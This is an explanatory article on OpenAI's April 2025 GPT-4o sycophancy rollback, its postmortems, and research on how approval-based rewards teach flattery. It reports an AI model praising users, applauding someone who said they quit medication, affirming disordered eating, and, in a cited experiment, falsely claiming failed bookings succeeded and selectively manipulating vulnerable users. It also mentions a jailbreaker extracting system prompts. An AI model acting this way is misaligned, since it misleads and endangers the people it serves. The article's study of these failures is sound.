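# OpenAI's public postmortems on the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

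## What happened to ChatGPT in the last week of April 2025?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and agree with them, sometimes about things that could hurt them. Within days, the company rolled back the update, replacing the new version with an earlier one. It then published two postmortems explaining what had gone wrong, why the company had missed it and what would change.

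ChatGPT answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT offered several such models in April 2025, and GPT-4o was the default. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for a series of models. It put the first into ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept retraining it. Its model release notes list updates in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. Users often had trouble finding out what had changed. In the August 2024 entry, OpenAI said that it would like to describe exactly how the answers differed, but that how to measure and communicate such changes was still a research problem. When the March 2025 update came out, the programmer and blogger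 Simon Willison (2025) complained that the release notes for what looked like a significant upgrade amounted to a single tweet.

### Sycophancy, training and testing

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear instead of what is accurate or good for the user. For example, if someone asks whether a dull short story is ready to send to a magazine, a sycophantic model calls it stunning instead of mentioning the slow opening. If the same person comes back an hour later and says the story is rubbish, the model agrees with that too. OpenAI already had a rule against this in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote there that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time" (quoted in Nolan (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*).

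A model can learn to flatter users during training. OpenAI's second postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains its models. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned from a large amount of text, and trains it further on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score called a reward signal, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight it gives each one shapes the resulting model.

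When the scores come from people's judgments, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, so developers usually collect a smaller set of judgments, such as which of two answers a person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers. But if people tend to prefer answers that praise them, the reward model will score praise highly and the chatbot will learn to give it.

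OpenAI tests a new version before releasing it to everyone. An offline evaluation tests it on a fixed set of prompts, such as maths problems or sample conversations, without real users. Developers can easily rerun it to compare versions, but it measures only what someone thought to include. In an A/B test, a small share of users get the new version, and the company compares their behaviour and ratings with everyone else's. The data include thumbs up or down, choices between two side-by-side answers, and how people use the product. This can reveal problems that the fixed prompts miss, but it also measures what people like in the moment, which may be misleading when the model flatters them.

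### From the rollout to the first complaints

In March, before the April update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human had, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. That Friday, Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality" (reproduced in Neowin, 2025). OpenAI's release notes listed better timing in saving memories (facts about a user that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to another), stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive", but did not mention flattery.

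The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here’s why* (2025) dates Altman's first acknowledgement of the flattery to Friday, April 25, when a user on X wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately" and Altman agreed and said he would fix it. The user had had the new version for a day or so at most, and may well have been describing the one before it. An article of April 26, later incorporated into The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), has Altman conceding that the new version "glazes too much" (slang for heaping on praise).

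Complaints accumulated over the weekend while OpenAI, by its own account, monitored early usage and feedback. A thread on the company's developer forum, *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, opened with a list of highly ranked Reddit posts from the previous twelve hours. Their titles included "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?" and one that described the new version as "the most misaligned model ever released". One participant in the thread disagreed, finding GPT-4o much the same as before, only chattier.

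### What the model told people

The screenshots that spread that weekend ranged from silly to alarming. Most of the famous ones came from people testing how far the model would go, a detail that later retellings tend to omit.

The best-known comic case is a business plan for selling literal "shit on a stick". A Reddit user submitted it to ChatGPT and posted the prompt and reply. The reply, which Willison quoted at length on April 30, called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". According to the post's title, ChatGPT also advised the user to put $30,000 into it. VentureBeat (2025) described the plan as a gag idea, and nobody seems to have taken it as sincere. Another user claimed to have steered a runaway trolley into three cows and two cats to save a toaster, a scenario CNN (2025) called "clearly made-up". ChatGPT answered that the choice was not wrong,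 but revealed what the user valued.

In one of two easily confused exchanges about medication, a user wrote that they had stopped their "meds" and gone through a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." CNN reported the exchange, as did the BBC's Gerken in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. Gerken traced it to a person on Reddit and got no comment on it from OpenAI. Neither outlet said whether the person had really stopped taking medication, so that remains uncertain.

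The second was a test by AISafetyMemes, an X account critical of the AI industry. The account sent GPT-4o a message from an imaginary person who had stopped taking medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. GPT-4o answered "good for you" and praised the writer's strength and courage. A VentureBeat (2025) report from April 28 called the message an "example prompt", and the outlet's later article said outright that the user was pretending. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed it as a reported case in which a user "claimed" to have stopped their medication and to be hearing the signals, without indicating that the message was made up.

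ChatGPT's encouragement of disordered eating also came from a test. A user pretending to have an eating disorder wrote about embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT responded with affirmations including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes the exchange and credits Bloomberg.

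The staging of these examples matters little for judging the model, because GPT-4o had only the text to go on and could have given the same reply to a person who meant every word. But staged prompts don't show that anyone was harmed, and a screenshot doesn't show how often such answers occurred, or what earlier messages and personal settings lay behind them. The examples that look like ordinary use are milder. ChatGPT told one user, who had compared a vase with a photograph by Josef Sudek, that he was "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". Another user, whom VentureBeat quoted on April 28, said that their sister, who does not work in technology, was finding ChatGPT hard to trust. A Reddit user said that ChatGPT had told a friend with relationship troubles that every negative thought was right and that the couple should break up. That story is second-hand, but it is closer than the toaster example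 to how most people would have encountered the problem.

### The prompt change and the rollback

On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he added that parts of it were very good. He said fixes were coming, some that day and some during the week.

OpenAI made the first change late that night. It rewrote the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users normally do not see, and left the model itself unchanged. Rewriting the prompt takes far less work than retraining a model, and the new wording applies to everyone at once. OpenAI did not publish the old or new version at the time. Willison asked on X whether anyone had captured them. A well-known jailbreaker, a person who tricks chatbots into breaking their rules, had extracted both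 from ChatGPT, and Willison compared them.

In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation, and to try to "match the user’s vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". It also asked for authentic conversation and genuine curiosity. In the new prompt, OpenAI removed that passage and told the model to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct, "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and maintain professionalism and "grounded honesty".

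OpenAI confirmed that the system prompt's line about vibes had not caused the sycophancy, although one of its model designers, Aidan McLaughlin, had earlier encouraged the suspicion that it did. He wrote on Monday that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. Willison said on April 30 that, in the absence of a denial, he had decided to believe this explanation. He later corrected his comparison of the two prompts to include OpenAI's confirmation, noting that the rewrite was a stopgap until the rollback was done and that, according to other observers, the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) likewise stressed that OpenAI had released a new set of weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A prompt can work against a habit learned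 in training without removing it from the weights.

As a second fix, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday, April 28. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day. Lambert puts the whole episode at about three and a half days, but it lasted closer to five, counting from when the first users received the update on Thursday to when the last paying customers were rolled back on Tuesday.

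It isn't entirely clear which version the rollback restored. The Batch reported that it was one from November 2024. OpenAI called it only "the previous GPT‑4o version", which, going by its release notes, most naturally means the March 27 update. If so, the rollback returned users to a model that Altman seems to have included in his complaint about "the last couple" of updates.

### The two posts

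OpenAI published its first explanation, a short post, on Tuesday, April 29. The company said it had withdrawn an update that was "overly flattering or agreeable", blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and listed remedies, including changes to training and more control for users over ChatGPT's personality. Willison found the post "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that it existed on OpenAI's news site at all.

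The second, on Friday, May 2, is several times as long and much more specific. In it OpenAI named a new reward signal built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor, and admitted that it had gone ahead with the launch although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. It also conceded that it had not announced the update proactively, having expected it to be a fairly subtle one. (Altman's post of April 25 was an announcement of a sort, though nobody could have learned from it what to look out for.)

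OpenAI's description of the fault also changed over those three days. On Tuesday, the company wrote about flattery and interactions that could be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress". On Friday, it said that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

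## How did OpenAI explain the flattery?

In its first post, OpenAI blamed the flattery on focusing too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, it said that several changes to the model's training had each looked fine alone but caused problems in combination. Both explanations involve the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, but in different roles.

On April 29, OpenAI wrote that it starts from the principles in its Model Spec and teaches its models to apply them by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", which it presented as routine. It said its mistake was focusing too much on how people react to an answer in the moment and too little on how their interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On May 2, it described this feedback as part of what had changed, because the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on it.

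Both statements could be true. OpenAI may have used thumbs data earlier to pick out good and bad examples, or to compare finished versions, and only in April made it a reward, a score the model is trained to raise, though it has not said so. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took the May 2 post to mean that the company had used thumbs data as a reward for the first time. That is the natural reading, though "additional" in the post might only mean one more signal of a kind OpenAI already had.

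The two diagnoses also call for different remedies. If the trouble lay in short-term reactions, OpenAI could measure satisfaction over a longer period, and on April 29 it promised to weight that heavily. But if users' approval had displaced a better signal, long-term approval might displace it too, since a person can be happy for months with a chatbot that agrees with them. On May 2, OpenAI did not mention long-term satisfaction again, and the improvements it listed concerned how it reviews, tests and announces models, not the rewards.

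The May 2 account is more tentative than most summaries of it. OpenAI called it an "early assessment", said each change "may have played a part", and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

### How a new reward can dilute an old one

OpenAI makes each ChatGPT update by running the later stages of training again. First, supervised fine-tuning teaches a base model to imitate good answers. This sets the model's starting style, including any flattery in the examples. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. Staff test many small adjustments to this process separately and merge the promising ones into a single model. For the April update, these included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

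OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. A user asks whether a weak job application is ready to send. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal but only 0.5 on user approval, because some people dislike hearing it. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the share of the total weight that goes to user approval, the combined scores are:

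- honest answer: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher when user approval has more than a third of the weight (0.6*w* > 0.2).

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

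This can happen without anyone reducing the primary signal's weight. Suppose that weight stays at 1 while developers test two new signals, each with a weight of 0.3 and each scoring the two answers as user approval does. With one new signal, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.95 to 0.87. With both, it scores lower, 1.10 to 1.14. A developer who tested each change alone would have seen nothing wrong, which is roughly what OpenAI reported. The example fits the thumbs signal better than the other two changes, memory and fresher data, which are not obviously rewards. OpenAI did not explain how they would weaken a reward signal.

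The effect of a reward gap of 0.1 depends on how strongly training favours higher-reward answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates this effect for an idealised form of RLHF, in which the developer maximises reward while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With β set at 10 and half the weight on user approval, a model that began by giving the honest and the flattering answer equally often would end up flattering 73% of the time, while a model that began by flattering 1% of the time would reach only about 2.7%. With a fifth of the weight on user approval, the first model would instead end up flattering 31% of the time.

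Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones, where r is an answer's reward and β is how strongly the model is pushed toward higher reward. When β is small, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common, even if correcting answers have a higher average reward.

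### Whether people's ratings favour flattery

All of this assumes that people rate flattery above honesty. Researchers had evidence of that preference well before the GPT-4o update, though it was weaker than the invented scores suggest.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset collected by the AI developer Anthropic. People had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the paired answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to choose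 the more truthful answer.

They then wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the preference model (a reward model trained on such choices) behind Anthropic's Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. So a reward built on such choices leans mildly towards agreement, and strongly when the alternative is a correction without an explanation.

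A newer Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), graded how far answers validated the user in three sets of human choices and found that the preference for validation varied. People chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers to their own questions, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three sets. Much of this preference appeared in cases where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

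The exception bears directly on ChatGPT. Where users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the graders considered wrong, the lean towards validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's votes are the most like thumbs ratings, because they come from users judging replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt would produce a more sycophantic model than ratings from a stranger, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favour the answer that confirms it. They did not test this, and the three datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it. Still, the pattern suggests that the studies of paid raters understate the problem with thumbs data.

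### What happens when developers train on approval

About six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs up or down from language models playing the users. In one setting, the user told a chatbot therapist about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs up for encouragement. The model learned to encourage the wish within a few rounds of training. In another setting, a booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through.

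They also ran a version in which only 2% of the simulated patients rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise those patients from the descriptions in their prompts, encouraged them, and behaved properly with the rest. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to stop this, even when they made up three quarters of it.

That experiment was more extreme than OpenAI's training. Simulated approval was the main training signal, whereas OpenAI also used other signals that counteracted it. Williams and colleagues also wrote the feedback rules themselves and conceded that some were unrealistic. The results show what training on approval can teach a model when little else restrains it, but they provide little evidence of how much a smaller amount of such training would change GPT-4o.

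The closest published parallel comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which Meta AI chatbot replies users would give a heart emoji, or "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted Love reactions. The versions differed only in the weight of the Love reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers compared them in an A/B test on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

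Users gave the 0.1 version 9.7% more hearts than the version without the Love reward, and the 0.3 version 28% more. Their average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, and their safety scores also fell. The tone became more cheerful, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, users had often given hearts to warm farewells, and the 0.3 version began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, sometimes in every turn. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

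This is good evidence that adding a user-approval reward to an existing mix can visibly change a chatbot's personality, even when approval has under a quarter of the total weight. It also supports a trade-off between the signals, since helpfulness fell as the weight on Love rose. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed with users' mistakes, although they did find that their Love reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Meta also used heart reactions rather than thumbs-up ratings and trained each reward on its own set of prompts, so its weights don't correspond to OpenAI's.

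Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on public reward models. For each of several thousand questions with a mistaken hint or challenge from the user, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a separate model write several answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the theory predicted, choosing from more answers made the winner sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest, which were the majority. The reward models were small, and the agreeing answers may have scored higher partly because of an encouraging style, since the instructions that produced them also affected their tone. The researchers also tested one model before and after reinforcement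 learning, and it was more sycophantic across the whole set of questions afterward.

### The case for looking earlier in training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual emphasis on feedback as a cause of sycophancy. They tested released copies of three open models from every stage of training for three kinds of sycophancy: caving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, echoing a user's opinions, and giving excessive validation in personal advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one of the others, it reduced how often Tülu 3 abandoned a correct answer, from 50.9% to 45.1%.

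Sharma and colleagues had seen hints of this in 2023. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and the training increased some kinds of sycophancy while leaving others about the same.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account. Yang and colleagues asked where all of a model's sycophancy comes from, whereas OpenAI was explaining why one version of GPT-4o was worse than the previous one. The open models also learned from curated comparisons, not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by users of a live product. The formal analysis can accommodate both results, because earlier training sets how often the model flatters to begin with and the reward multiplies that. The findings do make the neglected items on OpenAI's list more interesting. Fresher data, for example, has had almost no attention compared with the thumbs signal. OpenAI did not say whether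 this meant new examples for supervised fine-tuning, but if it did, then a training stage that has been shown to be able to teach sycophancy had changed as well.

### Memory

OpenAI said it had seen cases in which saved facts about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". Researchers have since found such evidence, at least for other models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave models two weeks of real context from 38 users. Of the kinds of context they tested, memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, including a 45% increase for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests three popular memory systems and also concludes that they may increase sycophancy.

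Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison. They placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before a message from that user, and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should have objected. The rate rose for every model, by an average of about seven percentage points. The increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, but 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in ChatGPT. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the rise.

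None of this shows that memory contributed to the April failure. The effects appear as soon as a model reads the profile, without retraining, so they were presumably present in the earlier GPT-4o too. The April release notes did mention better timing in saving memories, which could have given the model more or different personal facts. OpenAI has not said whether it did.

### What OpenAI did not publish

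OpenAI has never released the weights it gave its reward signals before or after the update, or said what the primary signal was. This matters because a signal can favour flattery even if its name sounds harmless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One set of rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on each set, and on an opposite set that played the value down. Wrongful agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rules and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The researchers chose values they expected to cause trouble, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. Without knowing what OpenAI's primary signal rewarded, outsiders can't judge how strongly it limited sycophancy,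 or whether it was designed to.

There is also no published figure for how much more sycophantic the April version was than the March one, and OpenAI has not shown what each change did alone. The standard way to find out is to retrain the model with one change removed at a time and compare the results. If removing the thumbs signal had returned sycophancy to its old level, that would have been strong evidence for OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI did test its adjustments separately before merging them, and said that each had "looked beneficial individually". But it had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, so those tests may not have measured it.

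The mechanism OpenAI described is plausible and fits what researchers have found elsewhere, but only OpenAI can check whether it accounts for most of what happened in April 2025. Later papers add less independent support than their number might suggest, because some of them, including the one by Shapira and colleagues, cite OpenAI's own posts as an example of the effect.

### Whether approval should be a reward at all

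Some critics thought OpenAI had not learned enough from the episode. Lowe welcomed the May 2 post but wrote that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, called the company's use of user feedback in training misguided and said it would "inevitably lead to further issues like this one".

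Shear argued that reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever raises its score, including shortcuts. If the score comes from maths problems or a test of accuracy, the model may find answers that pass the test but don't hold up, which didn't worry Shear much. If the score comes from users, the shortcuts manipulate users. He wanted developers to stop training on signals from users altogether.

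OpenAI both blamed and defended the thumbs signal in the same post. It wrote that the signal is "often useful" because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is a reasonable point about the thumbs-down, which can flag a wrong answer or a misunderstood request that no test had covered, but it doesn't justify using the thumbs-up. The thumbs-down is also flawed, since people can use it on a correct answer they didn't like. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that their Love reward sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused, and that filtering the training data barely helped.

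They nevertheless make the better case for using such data. Paid raters follow researchers' guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want. Meta's users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week. This is only a correlation, and a flattering chatbot might also keep people coming back, but a developer who ignores users' reactions will miss real failures.

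Dropping user approval would not eliminate sycophancy. Paid raters also lean towards agreement, as do models that have only been through supervised fine-tuning. Even rewards that Shear considers safe may not be neutral. OLMo 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues studied, sided with users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a further stage that used verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer. This is only one model on one test, but it casts doubt on a clear distinction between safe and unsafe rewards.

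A model can learn about individual users, whereas a paid rater is usually a stranger. Williams and colleagues point out that with paid raters, a model therefore benefits only from tricks that work on the average rater. A user's messages can reveal that they are lonely or easily led, and the model can adapt to that person. This makes user approval riskier than other feedback, but it doesn't make disaster inevitable. The version of Meta's chatbot with the smaller Love weight did not start repeating goodbyes, though it lost some helpfulness while gaining hearts.

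The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer can reliably limit the signal's influence. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would do this, a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the invented example where user approval has half the weight, subtracting 0.1 from the flattering answer's score would be enough to stop training from making that answer more common. But the penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement. They warn that agreement is often implicit and that training against a faulty detector will exploit its faults.

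Lowe's worry about unknown failures is harder to address with a formula. Williams and colleagues' model scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests after the training that targeted 2% of users. They suggest that developers inspect suspicious conversations from the training, which nobody outside the company can do.

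## What did OpenAI's tests miss, and why was the update launched anyway?

Before releasing the April update to everyone, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, safety evaluations and an A/B test, and the results were good enough for the company to go ahead. Hands-on testing by staff produced a vague warning, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. The company described these checks on May 2 but did not give any scores, the number of testers or the size of the A/B test. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2025) called OpenAI's account worth reading but noted that "many concrete details are lacking".

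### The fixed tests

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find a model. For this update the results "generally looked good", especially on the tests of behaviour, even though the model's behaviour was the problem.

OpenAI said its tests weren't "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy and that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations" for it. It did not explain what its personality tests measured. If they checked, say, whether the model sounded friendly and kept to a requested tone, a sycophantic model would still pass. The grading could also have been at fault. Developers often use a second model to grade answers, and a grader trained on people's preferences would share their bias towards agreement.

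The missing test is harder to excuse because OpenAI had a written rule to test against. The Model Spec in force at the launch, which OpenAI (2025) had published two weeks earlier, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under it, the facts in an answer should not change with the user's phrasing, and an assistant asked to critique a user's work should be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one of the section's sample bad answers, the assistant praises the imagery in a user's haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room but doesn't mention that the poem departs from the usual syllable pattern.

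Rules like these are easy to turn into tests. A developer can ask a model the same factual question with and without the user's opinion, and count how often the answer changes. It can also submit flawed poems and check whether the replies mention the flaws.

Tests copied from that section might still have missed the worst of what happened in April, because its examples concern a definition of the electoral college, the haiku and a question about presidents, and none involves a person in distress. OpenAI announced only in October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it had made the Model Spec more explicit about not affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. In April it was already researching emotional reliance and mirroring (presumably a model's habit of reflecting the user's mood), but neither line of work had become part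 of its launch checks.

### Safety tests for a different kind of user

Some of OpenAI's safety evaluations were launch-blocking, meaning a bad result alone could stop a release. The company described these as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". In a typical test of this kind, someone asks for help with a cyberattack, and the model passes by refusing. In the April conversations, the person at risk was the user and the harmful reply was a warm one, so a model could pass every refusal test and still congratulate someone on stopping their medication.

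OpenAI also tested how the model answered in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health, and these tests came closest to what went wrong. But in the best-known medication exchange, the user announced a decision instead of asking a question, and ChatGPT applauded it. OpenAI did not report how the update scored on these tests or whether they included messages like that one. The update evidently did well on the safety tests overall, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose the candidates for its user trial from the versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

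OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block launches. It reserved red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into behaving badly, for frontier models and risky new product features. This update, which OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle, presumably didn't qualify. So even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the release unless the company had also decided to let a bad score block a launch.

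### What users' ratings can show

The A/B test was the only one of the four checks that involved ordinary users, and they seemed to like the new version.

The model's better score in the trial should have reassured OpenAI less than it did. The company had added thumbs ratings to the model's training rewards, and then counted thumbs ratings when evaluating the model. The better score shows that the model learned to win approval, but not how, because a more useful answer and a more flattering one can both earn a thumbs-up.

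*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later tested how people react to chatbots that differ mainly in flattery. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some got a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the rest got one that did not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test scored on ratings and repeat use would probably have favoured the sycophantic chatbot, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

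However, users don't always prefer more flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares a baseline assistant with an objective one and two that are sycophantic to different degrees. Participants rated the most sycophantic version 4.47 on average for respect and the objective one 3.66. But the baseline had the highest trust and the highest satisfaction, at 4.41 against 3.76 for the objective version. Bluntness seems to have lowered ratings more than extra praise raised them. Participants also exchanged about the same number of messages with all four versions, so a developer would have learned almost nothing from the amount of use. These results suggest that a trial might catch an extremely sycophantic version, but would also count against one that OpenAI had made more candid.

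*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding by Noshin and colleagues that people are unlikely to notice sycophancy while it is happening. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, gives an example from that April, when ChatGPT called Goldman's material for an outline "amazing" and "a game-changer". The praise felt good at first, so a rating given in the first few minutes would have missed Goldman's later doubt about whether the chatbot would ever say that an idea was second-rate.

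This may partly explain why trial users liked a version that people mocked online within days. But the people who posted mocking screenshots may not be typical either. OpenAI did not say how users as a whole rated the update after its release.

### Seventy people in 100,000

Serious harm creates a separate problem for an A/B test, because it is likely to be rare and the test compares averages.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because such conversations are hard to detect and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of them. The estimate also dates from months after the April update, and it does not measure harm that ChatGPT caused, since many of these people would have had symptoms anyway.

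In a hypothetical trial of a new version with 100,000 people, 0.07% would be 70 people in that state. Suppose 80% of users normally approve of the version they get. If all 70 disapproved of the new one, it would lose the 56 approvals expected from them, and the overall approval rate would fall from 80% to 79.944%. Chance alone typically produces a difference about three times as large between two groups of this size. The 70 might also approve of the new version, since a person with a grand delusion may be delighted with a chatbot that affirms it. If all of them did, the rate would rise to 80.014%, and encouraging their delusions would have very slightly improved the new version's result.

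OpenAI could have learned more from the same number of users by counting how many showed signs of psychosis or mania. If monitors had found 70 such people per 100,000 with the old version and 100 with the new one, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. But in April 2025 the company had no such count. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A trial would also have to run long enough for a delusion to develop, which can take weeks, and OpenAI did not say how long this one lasted.

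### The testers' warning

Experienced OpenAI model designers who know the Model Spec well talk to each new model, partly to catch what the automated tests and A/B trials miss. OpenAI informally calls this hands-on testing a "vibe check". Some of the designers said the April version "felt" slightly off, but by OpenAI's account they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged".

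OpenAI wrote that it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers' vibe checks.

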